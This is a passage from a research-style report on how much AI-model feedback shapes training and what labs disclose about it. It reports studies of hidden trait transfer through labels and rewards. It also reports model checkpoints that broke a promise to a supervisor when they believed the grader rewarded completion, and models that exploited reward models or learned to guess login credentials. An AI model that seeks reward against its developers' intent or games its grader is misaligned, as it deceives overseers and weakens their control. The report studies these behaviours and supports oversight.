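Early studies of model judges reported that they preferred their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in the usual test. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so it may vote for its own wrong answer out of confusion. They therefore gave the judge another model's wrong answer to the same question and compared its votes:

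self-preference = chance of voting for its own wrong answer − chance of voting for another model's wrong answer

On open-ended AlpacaEval questions, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 37.6%. Subtracting its votes for other models' inferior answers left 4.9 percentage points. The team applied this control to 37,448 evaluations from reproductions of four earlier studies, and it explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance. Some larger models still had a clear bias, including Llama 3.3 70B, with 23.3 points on multiple-choice questions.

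Part of what remains may depend on whether the judge knows who wrote an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when judges did not have this information. When the researchers labelled answers "self" or "other", judges raised the scores of those labelled "self" and lowered the scores of those labelled "other", regardless of who had written them. A lab can remove this bias by hiding authorship.

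But hiding authorship may not be enough. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found that every one favoured its own outputs to some degree. Judges built on Qwen models also favoured the outputs of other Qwen-based models in nine of 12 pairings. It is unclear how much of this bias would remain under Roytburg and colleagues' control.

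During training, a judge scores a model that has learned from it more often than it scores its own work. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this case by training small models on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then having the large models judge the small ones against one another. If each of two judges gives the model it taught a 60% win rate, and the other judge gives that model 40%, the paper's leakage score is 20%.

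| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT and Gemini models. Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, so a close relationship makes bias likely but not certain. Much of the bias concerned style. For GPT and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style.

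Li and colleagues also varied the amount of synthetic text from 10% to 70% of the training set. Leakage rose with the amount, and they found no safe threshold. This is the best evidence from these experiments that quantity matters, but the models were learning to imitate text, not learning from feedback. When the small models learned only from the large models' comparisons between answers, the score was 5.2%. The evidence therefore supports a modest effect of relatedness for feedback, but it doesn't show how that effect would change with the share.

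### Traits that pass through numbers, labels and scores

A judge can also pass on traits unrelated to the answers it scores. The evidence builds on subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They told a model to be obsessed with an animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers alone, and the copy often came to prefer that animal.

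The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights. It vanished when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on the prompt. A model trained with Qwen's standard opening instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given those instructions, but in only 12.9% without them. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

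However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained a whole network, using the small research model Pythia. They also tested whether the teacher and student must have a common origin. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the control group. The typical increase among these students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students did so, and the typical increase was 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a common origin, but it is far stronger with one.

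Some of these experiments used on-policy distillation, which is a form of feedback. A few hundred distinct texts, each reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts did.

Even by choosing between two answers, a judge can pass a trait to the model trained on its choices. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen2.5-7B write number sequences and a second copy, told to love a particular animal, choose between them. Training on these choices made the first copy favour that animal more, and training on the reversed choices made it favour the animal less. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. But the researchers determined each choice by subtracting a neutral judge's score from the biased judge's score, which isolates the bias in a way that ordinary training would not.

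In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed that subtraction and used standard GRPO. Their models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote made-up words or numbers, and a biased copy of the same model scored them. A copy told to love elephants, for example, tended to favour made-up words that shared letters with "elephant". GRPO compares each answer with others in its group, so even a slight but consistent preference changes which answers it reinforces.

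The trait passed to the trained model in 17 of 48 set-ups. The effect was very small, typically a change of around 7% in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and the model's choice of animals when asked barely changed. But when Kim and Choi used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies appeared in the model's answers. They detected no transfer with judges from another model family.

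These experiments suggest that independence matters, but none of them varied the fraction of rewards that came from a biased judge, so they do not show how the danger grows with the machine share. They also used the probability that the judge gave to the text as the reward, whereas many labs would ask the judge for a written verdict.

Human re-grading may not catch this kind of problem. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes biases that pass through training data with little or no trace that a person or a model judge could see. One method only selects pairs from an existing set of preferences. The selection could be biased even if every label looked reasonable to a reviewer, so a lab would have to look for the bias in the trained model.

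### Models that learn to follow the grader

Reward-seeking is a different danger, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader acts the same as one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader.

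The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other version reversed the two preferences. The team then gave the models a programming task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

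| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise, grader wants completion | Broke the promise, grader wants honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the measure that the team used for its other coding experiments, where it keeps results near 0% or 100% comparable with the rest:

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

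Here a and b are the two rates of promise-breaking. On coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later copies also sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that they had become more responsive to documents of any kind.

The study compares different amounts of reinforcement learning, not different sources of reward, so it does not test whether the share of model feedback matters. The invented documents describe an automated code grader, and a run that used this kind of grader could have a machine share of 0%. A low share therefore does not guarantee that a model won't seek reward. The quality of the rewards does seem to matter. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, beliefs about the grader shifted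 a coding habit by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

Re-grading training answers would not reliably expose a reward-seeker either, because its answers look right whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. A lab has to test situations in which the model believes the grader rewards behaviour the developer doesn't want.

### The facts to report beside a share

None of these experiments shows that raising the machine share is harmful in itself, but none varied the share of rewards from a related judge while keeping everything else fixed. Until someone runs that experiment, a lab should keep reporting the share as a measure of exposure. A bias in a judge that issues 2% of the rewards has far fewer chances to affect the model than the same bias in a judge that issues 90%. To interpret the share, an outsider also needs the facts below.

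| Fact | What the lab should state | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common origin | The closest known link between each judge and the trained model | Tang and colleagues; Kim and Choi |
| Current accuracy | How well the judge matches fresh human judgements on answers from late in training | Ye and Benton |
| Relative ability | Whether the judge is stronger than the trained model and its other teachers | Sharma and colleagues |
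| Knowledge of authorship | Whether the judge could tell who wrote the answer | Chae and colleagues |
| Independent evaluation | Whether people, or a model unrelated to both, checked the result | Li and colleagues |
| Response to the grader | How behaviour changes when the grader and the developer seem to disagree | Højmark and colleagues |

The first fact can be a number:

related share = rewards from models with a common origin / all rewards

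In the hypothetical run described earlier, the reward model issued 10 million of the 20 million rewards and the model judge issued 4 million. If the reward model started from the same pretrained network as the trained model, and the judge came from an unrelated developer, the related share is 50%. If the judge is instead an earlier version of the trained model, the related share is 70%. The machine share is 70% in both cases.

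A run can have a high related share without any AI feedback. Lee and colleagues built all their reward models, including those that learned only from human preferences, on the same small PaLM 2 model that they were training. A run that used one of the human-preference reward models would have a traced share of 0% and a related share of 100%. The trait-transfer experiments did not test such reward models, so it is unclear whether human labels make a common origin harmless.

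A lab that calls a judge "unrelated" to the trained model can only mean that it knows of no link between them. A judge from another company may have learned from web pages full of the trained model's earlier answers, or both may have learned from the same third model. Most developers do not disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check.

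## What labs' publications reveal about the share

Outsiders can look for the machine share, the fraction of feedback that came from models, in two kinds of document. A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies a model's release and deals mainly with safety tests, with a short section on training. A technical report explains how a developer built a model, usually one whose weights anyone can download. None of the documents discussed below gives the machine share. The closest figure is an upper limit for one stage of training, which readers can calculate from DeepSeek's account of its R1 model.

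### What the closed labs disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages, about one of which describes training. Anthropic says it trained the model on publicly available material from the web, other datasets (some of them private), and synthetic data that other models produced. It also says that post-training aimed at behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, and that workers on outside platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

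In the formula M / (M + H + P), the workers' choices show that H is above zero. Anthropic's statement that Claude ranks possible responses using its constitution suggests that M is also above zero. This evidence is consistent with a machine share of either 2% or 98%. The card for the model's successor did not narrow the range. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between its training summary and earlier ones.

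Anthropic discloses more about some of the facts that should be reported alongside a share. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when testers told it that Claude had written them, which no Claude model had done since Opus 4.7. If Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 as a judge in later training, it would have a reason to hide from the judge who wrote the answers. Anthropic also searched training episodes for remarks that showed awareness of being graded. These were more common in coding tasks than in alignment tasks, but a model can make them whether the grader is a program or another model.

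The card also reports that some computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that this behavior spread to other computer tasks. Anthropic audited every environment in that part of the training mix and removed the faulty ones from future runs, but the correction came too late for the released model.

An outsider still can't calculate an overturn rate or a re-grade rate. Anthropic says that experts read hundreds of transcripts, drawn in various ways, and that models helped review many more. But reading a transcript for signs of bad behaviour is different from re-grading an answer, and calculating a rate would also require the total number of grades used in training.

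OpenAI describes the training data for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as including public information, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It used practically the same sentence for GPT-5 a year earlier. People are listed as a source and models are not, but OpenAI introduces the list with "including", so models could also be a source.

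OpenAI's summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra, prepared under the EU's AI Act, describes the text as a mixture of public data, partners' data, synthetic data and human-generated text. The only size it gives is for the whole mixture, a ticked box for more than 10 trillion tokens. The 4 million verdicts in the earlier compute example involved reading and writing about 4.4 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of that amount, so a lab could replace all its human graders with models and still tick the same box.

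OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's alignment improved partly through changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Those changes could be better tests, clearer rubrics, a stronger model judge or more careful human labels, and each would affect the share of model-generated feedback differently.

Google has named all three sources of feedback. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data and AI-generated synthetic data among the training material. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier model, describes reinforcement learning that used verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards", in which a language model produces the score. Google gives no proportions, so outsiders can tell which terms of the formula are above zero but not how large they are.

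### What the open developers disclose

Developers of downloadable models more often explain who or what produced the rewards used in training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one stage in which the model trained on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, and a later stage that covered more than 20 kinds of task. The later stage used three kinds of reward: programmed rules, scores from an older Qwen model that compared each answer with a reference answer, and scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. Outsiders can tell from this that the reward model's scores derive from human judgments, but not how many of the rewards came from that model.

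Four other developers are useful comparisons. *Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes a model that grades some of its own answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes its rewards in unusual detail. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, published the training data as well as the method for *Olmo 3* (2025). *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, describes reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Some of these developers have since released newer models, such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

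| Document | Tasks | Answers | Criteria | Grades | Useful number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 card | Not stated | Other models wrote some synthetic data | Constitution, in part | Crowd workers select some preferences; rest not stated | None in the training section |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra descriptions | Not stated | Users, trainers, researchers and models supplied some data | Not stated | Not stated | Total text above 10 trillion tokens |
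| Google's Gemini documents | Not stated | People and models supplied some data | Not stated | People, programs and models | None for feedback |
| Qwen3 | Collected problems and prompts | Model in training; larger Qwen models for the small ones | Rules, reference answers, human preferences | Programs, an older Qwen model, a reward model | 3,995 problems in one stage |
| Kimi K2 | People and models | Model in training | Tests and the company's rubrics | Programs and the model itself | No split of rewards |
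| DeepSeek-R1 | Collected problems and prompts | Model in training | Rules, answer keys, learned preferences | Programs and two reward models | Training steps with each kind of reward |
| Olmo 3 | Public and model-written prompts | Other models, then the model in training | Tests, answer keys, judge instructions | Programs, a Qwen judge, a fixed rule | Full datasets |
| Magistral | Existing problems | Model in training | Answer keys and tests | Programs | About 73,000 problems |

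In the last stage of Magistral's training, programs checked the answers to about 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems, so the direct share for that stage is about 0%. But Mistral trained the larger of its two Magistral models from Mistral Medium 3, a finished assistant, and the Magistral paper doesn't explain who had judged that assistant's answers. The share for the whole of post-training could therefore be almost any value.

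Olmo 3 presents a different difficulty, even though its data is public. To build comparisons for the reasoning version of the model, Ai2 paired an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B and always marked the larger model's answer as the winner. No person or model compared the two answers. If the fixed rule counts as a program, the direct share of these labels is 0%, yet every label favours the way Qwen3-32B writes. Counting only judgements would miss that influence, which is a good reason to report where both the answers and the grades came from.

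A program can also apply a standard that a model wrote. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an automated agent that built small simulated environments, along with their tools, tasks and checking programs. DeepSeek kept 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, and these tasks make up about 5% of the roughly 85,000 prompts it lists for agent training. On those tasks, the direct share is 0% and the traced share is 100%. DeepSeek gave enough detail for an outsider to work this out, which would not have been possible if it had said only that it used "verifiable rewards".

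### An upper limit for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in alternating stages of imitation and reinforcement learning. In the first reinforcement stage, rules scored the answers, mainly by checking whether they were correct. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples and began a second reinforcement stage, which added general, everyday requests. Two reward models scored the answers to these requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

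The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. If every step scored the same number of answers, the reward models' part of the rewards in that stage can't have been more than:

400 / 1,700 = 24%

The true figure was probably well below that, because the last 400 steps also included problems that rules could score. If half of the answers in those steps came from general prompts, the reward models produced about 12% of the stage's rewards. Including the first stage would lower the figure further.

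The share of rewards that came from reward models depends on how often training used each prompt, which developers publish much less often than dataset sizes. DeepSeek lists about 78,000 general prompts and slightly more problems with checkable answers. Those counts alone would have been misleading, because an outsider might have guessed from them that reward models issued nearly half of the rewards.

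DeepSeek also says it added the preference rewards late because the model began to exploit the reward models when it trained with them for longer. The low share was therefore partly a response to the poor quality of model feedback on open-ended tasks. A developer with more robust judges could safely use them for longer and would report a higher share.

The rewards are harder to trace. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, so the helpfulness scores trace to a model. DeepSeek had each pair compared four times, varied the order of the answers, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It trained the safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe", but doesn't make clear whether people or models assigned the labels. If people did, the traced share would be lower than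 the direct share.

The 24% limit also leaves out judgements that DeepSeek-V3 made between the two reinforcement stages. For some of the 800,000 examples, the model compared a candidate answer with a reference answer to decide whether the example should enter the training set. DeepSeek used these verdicts to select text for imitation, never as rewards. A lab that reported only reward events would omit them, so labs should report filtering verdicts separately.

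### How Kimi K2 grades its own answers

In Moonshot's method for Kimi K2, the model judges its own answers to open-ended prompts. K2 writes several answers as the "actor", then acts as the "critic" by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranking them. The reward comes from this ranking.

People wrote at least some of the rubrics. A core set covers qualities Moonshot wants in every answer, such as clarity, relevance and a natural conversational tone. A second set forbids tricks the actor might use to win comparisons, such as praising the user's question at the start or explaining why its own answer is good. Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The critic may weigh most of these criteria against its own judgment of the answer, so the people who write the rubrics don't fully control the result.

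Moonshot first prepared the critic with a mix of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot updates the critic using the actor's results on problems with checkable solutions. Learning to predict which solutions pass an objective check is meant to make the critic a better judge of answers that no program can check.

This addresses the weakness Ye and Benton found in self-grading, where a model learned to exploit a fixed copy of itself. But a model that learns to check mathematics well may not judge tact or prose any better. Moonshot also acknowledges that its rubrics can favour answers that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous. Checkable problems would do little to correct that bias, because most of them have one definite answer.

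The critic issued all the rewards for the open-ended prompts, so their direct share is 100%. Their related share is also 100%, because the critic and the actor are the same model. Their traced share is unknown, because Moonshot doesn't break down the sources of the preference data that prepared the critic, and the critic's later updates came from programs. An outsider can't calculate any share for the whole run without knowing how many rewards the critic issued and how many came directly from programs.

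Self-grading can also take the form of distillation. Lambert explains in *Lecture 7* that a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it can use the same model as a teacher by giving it information it would not normally have. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 this way, using the hints about common bugs described earlier. It built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and combined this training with other signals, such as whether the code was correct. One review of a coding attempt may lead to one hint, several or none, so even a count of reviews would not be enough to work out how much of the training signal they produced.

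### Why distillation makes the counts harder to read

On-policy distillation has become common in open recipes, and Lambert lists Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models that used new forms of distillation. Some developers use several teachers at once. Separate teams train specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields, and the final model learns from all of them. For each prompt, the developer gives every teacher a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

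training loss = w₁ × distance from teacher 1 + w₂ × distance from teacher 2 + …

The distance measures how much the student's next-token probabilities differ from a teacher's on text the student wrote. For a programming question that involves statistics, a developer might give the programming teacher a weight of 0.7 and the mathematics teacher 0.3.

A teacher that scores every token can produce a very large number of judgements, so the direct share depends heavily on how they are counted. In the hypothetical run used earlier, models issued 14 million of 20 million rewards, a direct share of 70%. Suppose the developer adds 1 million answers of 1,000 tokens each and has a teacher score every token. Counting each answer once raises the direct share to 71% (15 million of 21 million). Counting each token score raises it to 99.4% (1,014 million of 1,020 million). A technical report that gives the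 number of distilled answers but not the counting method could support either figure.

The traced share also becomes harder to calculate. A mathematics specialist may have learned from programs that checked its answers, while a writing specialist may have learned from a model judge or from people. To trace the student's feedback, an outsider would need every teacher's training history and the weight each teacher had on each prompt.

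Lambert points out that token-by-token distillation usually requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, which is part of the reason it works so well within a lab's own family of models. So when a developer reports using this method, the teacher and student are probably closely related, and the related share for that part of training is probably high, even if the developer gives no number.

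### What Nemotron's 98% measured

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives the best-known figure for reliance on model-made data. Nvidia said that its pipeline synthesized over 98% of the data used for supervised fine-tuning and preference fine-tuning, and that the whole alignment process relied on only about 20,000 human-annotated examples. The 98% is therefore a share of training examples, which include both texts to imitate and comparisons between answers. It doesn't cover pretraining or measure the share of judgements made by models.

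Nvidia gave enough detail for a rough check. Imitation used about 800,000 coding examples and 200,000 general ones. Preference training used about 160,000 examples in a first round and 300,000 in later ones. If the 20,000 human-annotated examples are included in a total of 1.46 million, the synthetic part is:

1 − 20,000 / 1,460,000 = 98.6%

More than two-thirds of the total was text to imitate, which isn't feedback. To estimate the machine share of feedback, an outsider would have to exclude those million examples and find out how the 460,000 comparisons were decided. For some prompts, Nvidia used a known answer or a program to determine which response was better. For the rest, it first used a language model, then switched to a reward model because it was more accurate on difficult comparisons. Nvidia did not say how many comparisons were decided by each method.

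The reward model had learned from about 10,000 examples that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. If it had labelled all 460,000 comparisons, the direct share of those labels would have been 100% and the traced share 0%, while the share of synthetic data would still have been 98%. Nvidia's 98% figure is an accurate measure of synthetic data, but it is very weak evidence of whose judgement shaped the model.

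Meta took a more expensive route with Llama 3 in the same year. *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, described preference labels as the only human data left in the emerging recipe. Llama 3.1 went through six rounds of preference training, and the article estimated from Llama 2's numbers and rumours that Meta probably spent $10–20 million or more on preference data. At $1 to $10 a comparison, $10–20 million would buy 1 million to 20 million human judgements.

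Those human labels still led to a larger number of model judgements. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes having the model write, typically, 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and using a reward model to pick the best one, which the model then learns to imitate. Meta describes its methods at length and gives the percentage of human comparisons in each subject, such as coding and reasoning, but it does not give the total, which an outsider would most need. A year earlier, in *Llama 2* (2023), it had reported a total of more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

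### Lambert's reading of the balance

Without figures from the labs, informed judgement is the best guide to the balance. Lambert, who has worked on open post-training recipes including Tulu 3, concludes that synthetic data have replaced human data unevenly. He says synthetic data have "largely won" for the example answers that models imitate, because strong models now write better answers than most people can provide at scale. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

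Lambert reports that academic studies have found AI preferences perform about as well as human ones, but that frontier labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He suggests that some of the advantage may come from the prompts the labs have collected or from the indirect feedback they get from users. Later research favours having people label the hard cases and models label most of the others. According to Lambert, no study has determined the best balance across all subjects.

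Model judges make evaluations cheap to score, but people still have to create the benchmarks and establish the correct answers. Lambert also notes that few documented recipes use specialized judge models, since general frontier models are already good at judging. So when a lab says only that "a model" graded the answers, it was more likely a general model than a specialized one, and quite possibly one of the lab's own.

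Lambert's assessment helps to interpret the system cards. When a lab reports that it used synthetic data, it most likely means that models wrote many of the example answers. The phrase is not evidence that models also made most of the preference judgements. But Lambert has only an indirect view of the closed labs, and "mixed" could mean a machine share of 30% or 90%. The division of labour he describes also suggests that models make a high share of the judgements by count, even where people decide the cases that matter most.

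The commercial value of human preference data may explain why labs publish so little about it. A rival could use a count of human comparisons by subject to learn where a company was spending its money and how much data it might take to catch up.

### How selective publication distorts the picture

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 indicators to measure how much 13 companies disclosed about their main models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition, though part of the fall may reflect the revised indicators and a different set of companies. The researchers found that developers disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release.

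The index's data and annotation criteria include the material that companies commission from people, the treatment of data workers, and the sources and purposes of synthetic data. They don't cover the fraction of feedback that came from models, so a company could score well on data without disclosing enough for outsiders to calculate it.

IBM, which does not build the most capable models, came first in the ranking with 95 points, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta offer downloadable weights but all scored below the average, so downloadable weights did not guarantee openness about data. The developers that reveal most about training feedback are therefore a small and unusual group, and their practices may differ from those of the leading labs.

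Published figures could overstate the share of model-generated feedback in frontier training. Lambert notes that synthetic data opened the field to researchers who could not afford human labels. A developer with a small budget has a strong reason both to use model feedback and to publish an account of it, while a richer lab can buy expert judgements and keep the details private. Nemotron-4 fits this pattern. Its published figure was the most striking of its generation, but the Interconnects article observed that most people did not consider its post-training as strong as that of the leading models.

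Published figures could also understate the share. The leading labs have the best judge models and the most compute, so they may be able to use model feedback on tasks where a weaker judge would fail. DeepSeek limited preference rewards to 400 steps because R1 learned to exploit them, and a lab with a better judge might have used these rewards throughout training.

Suppose two open developers each have a machine share of 80% and three closed labs each have a share of 40%. If only the open developers publish their figures, an outsider's average is 80%, but the average for all five is 56%. If the closed labs are instead at 99%, the true average is about 91% and the published figure is too low. Sampling more open developers would make the 80% look better supported without showing which case was true.

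Researchers are also selective within each document, giving more space to a new method, such as Kimi K2's critic, than to a routine contract for human labels. Mistral's account of Magistral covers a stage in which programs did the grading but leaves out the earlier work on the assistant that Magistral started from. An outsider who counts the methods described in such documents can easily mistake what developers considered worth describing for what they used most often.

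## Which indicators would give early warning

System cards and technical reports appear after training has finished, which is too late to restore oversight of the run they describe. Early warning has to come from figures a lab collects during training. A useful indicator changes while people can still restore control, and it doesn't raise so many false alarms that staff learn to ignore it.

### How early a warning has to come

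An indicator leaves enough time to act if:

time from signal to loss of control > time to notice the signal + time to respond

Responding can take months, because a lab that has let re-grading lapse must find reviewers and teach them its rubrics. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, suggest two months as a reasonable time for a team to re-establish its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves. A lab that checks an indicator every quarter and needs two months to respond could need five months' warning. Bigger changes take longer, and Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, wrote that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation.

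Conditions inside a lab can change faster than that. Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a yearly survey could have missed the rise until it was over. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who recalls that people were still reading model-written code one or one and a half model generations ago. Reporting delays also shorten the warning time. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes the situation as of July 15, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers that gap long at the current pace.

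Checking more indicators, and checking them more often, catches problems sooner but also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, staff will investigate an average of one false alarm a month.

### Which indicators lead and which lag

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their 14 metrics are lagging indicators, which record automation that has already happened. By the time such a metric shows a worrying trend, there may be little time to intervene. They think benchmark scores on AI research tasks could be a leading indicator, but that nobody can yet turn those scores into precise predictions about real work.

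The machine share has the same limitation, since it counts judgements that models have already taken over. Some other measures of feedback should change sooner.

| Indicator | Leads or lags | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models' accuracy at judging | Leads | A lab is more likely to hand over judging once models do it well, though the score doesn't show when |
| Reward changes that AI agents may make without approval | Leads | The lab grants permission before the agents use it |
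| Rubrics waiting for a person to read them | Leads | A backlog builds up before approvers start to rush |
| Gap between the judge's scores and people's scores during a run | Leads | It can open while the lab can still return to an earlier copy of the model |
| Overturn rate | Lags for this run, leads for the next | People usually find the wrong grade after training has used it |
| Machine share | Lags | Models have already replaced people or programs |
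| Compute's share of research spending | Lags | Budgets change after the work does |
| Faults in the released model | Lags | Training has finished |

People's attention may also fall before their errors become visible. Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring attention from records of researchers' work with AI agents. The records could show how specific their instructions are, how often they question an agent, how long they inspect its output, and whether they correct its documentation. For training feedback, a lab could track how many minutes an approver spends on each rubric and how many changes they make.

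Bodkin and colleagues tested only one measure of this kind, comments in code review. They studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Another person reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI throughout this period, so a lab that tracked only this share would have missed the drop in comments.

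The fall in comments per line doesn't prove that reviewers were paying less attention. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, so reviewers may have been spreading about the same number of comments over more lines. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa, a researcher at METR, cites a METR trial in which developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. At Kwa's central estimate of 1.83, comments per line would fall to 55% of their earlier level even if reviewers commented on each feature as much as before. Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures as reasons to investigate, and say that stable figures are not evidence of good understanding.

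### Why percentages hide changes near 100%

A percentage gives poor warning when it is already near 100%. Suppose people review 2,000 of a judge's 50,000 judgements in a quarter, leaving 96% unreviewed. The volume then doubles every quarter, while the same staff keep reviewing 2,000.

| | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements per quarter | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
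| Reviewed | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Unreviewed | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.75% |
| Unreviewed per reviewed judgement | 24 | 49 | 99 | 199 | 399 |

The unreviewed share rises by less than four percentage points in a year, and on a chart that runs from 0% to 100% the line would look almost flat. Over the same year, the number of unreviewed judgements for each reviewed one rises more than sixteenfold. A lab should therefore report the ratio:

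unreviewed judgements per reviewed one = (1 − share reviewed) / share reviewed

The ratio also determines how many faulty judgements people miss when they review a random sample. For each one they see, they miss an average of 24 at the start of the year and 399 at the end. A random sample of 2,000 measures the judge's overall error rate equally well at both times, but by the end of the year a rare fault can distort sixteen times as many rewards before anyone sees it.

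The machine share is also easier to interpret as a ratio of model judgements to human ones. If people supply the rest of the feedback, a rise in the machine share from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the number of model judgements per human judgement, from 49 to 99. The ratio becomes unstable when people review only a handful of cases and is undefined when they review none, so the lab should also publish the number of judgements made by models and by people.

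Even the ratio can fail to show the most important change. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab could automate nearly all its research and still depend on people for one task, such as choosing the overall direction. Automating that task would barely change most metrics, but it could greatly speed up AI progress.

Training feedback could have a bottleneck of this kind. Suppose a lab revises its rewards in a cycle of 20 steps. Models complete 19 of them in a total of two hours, and the last step, human approval of the new rubrics, takes 48 hours. If the lab gives that step to a model that finishes in a few minutes, the automated share of steps rises only from 95% to 100%, but the cycle shrinks from 50 hours to a little over two. The lab can then revise its rewards about 24 times as often, and no person reads the new rubrics before the lab trains with them.

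A lab could keep a list of the decisions that only people may make and treat the removal of any item as a warning in itself. A percentage of tasks will not give good warning of such a change, because it counts every task as equally important.

### METR's review of a staff survey

Staff accounts of what they have noticed can be very weak evidence for early warning, though they seem easy to collect. In May 2026, METR published a review of one such case, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

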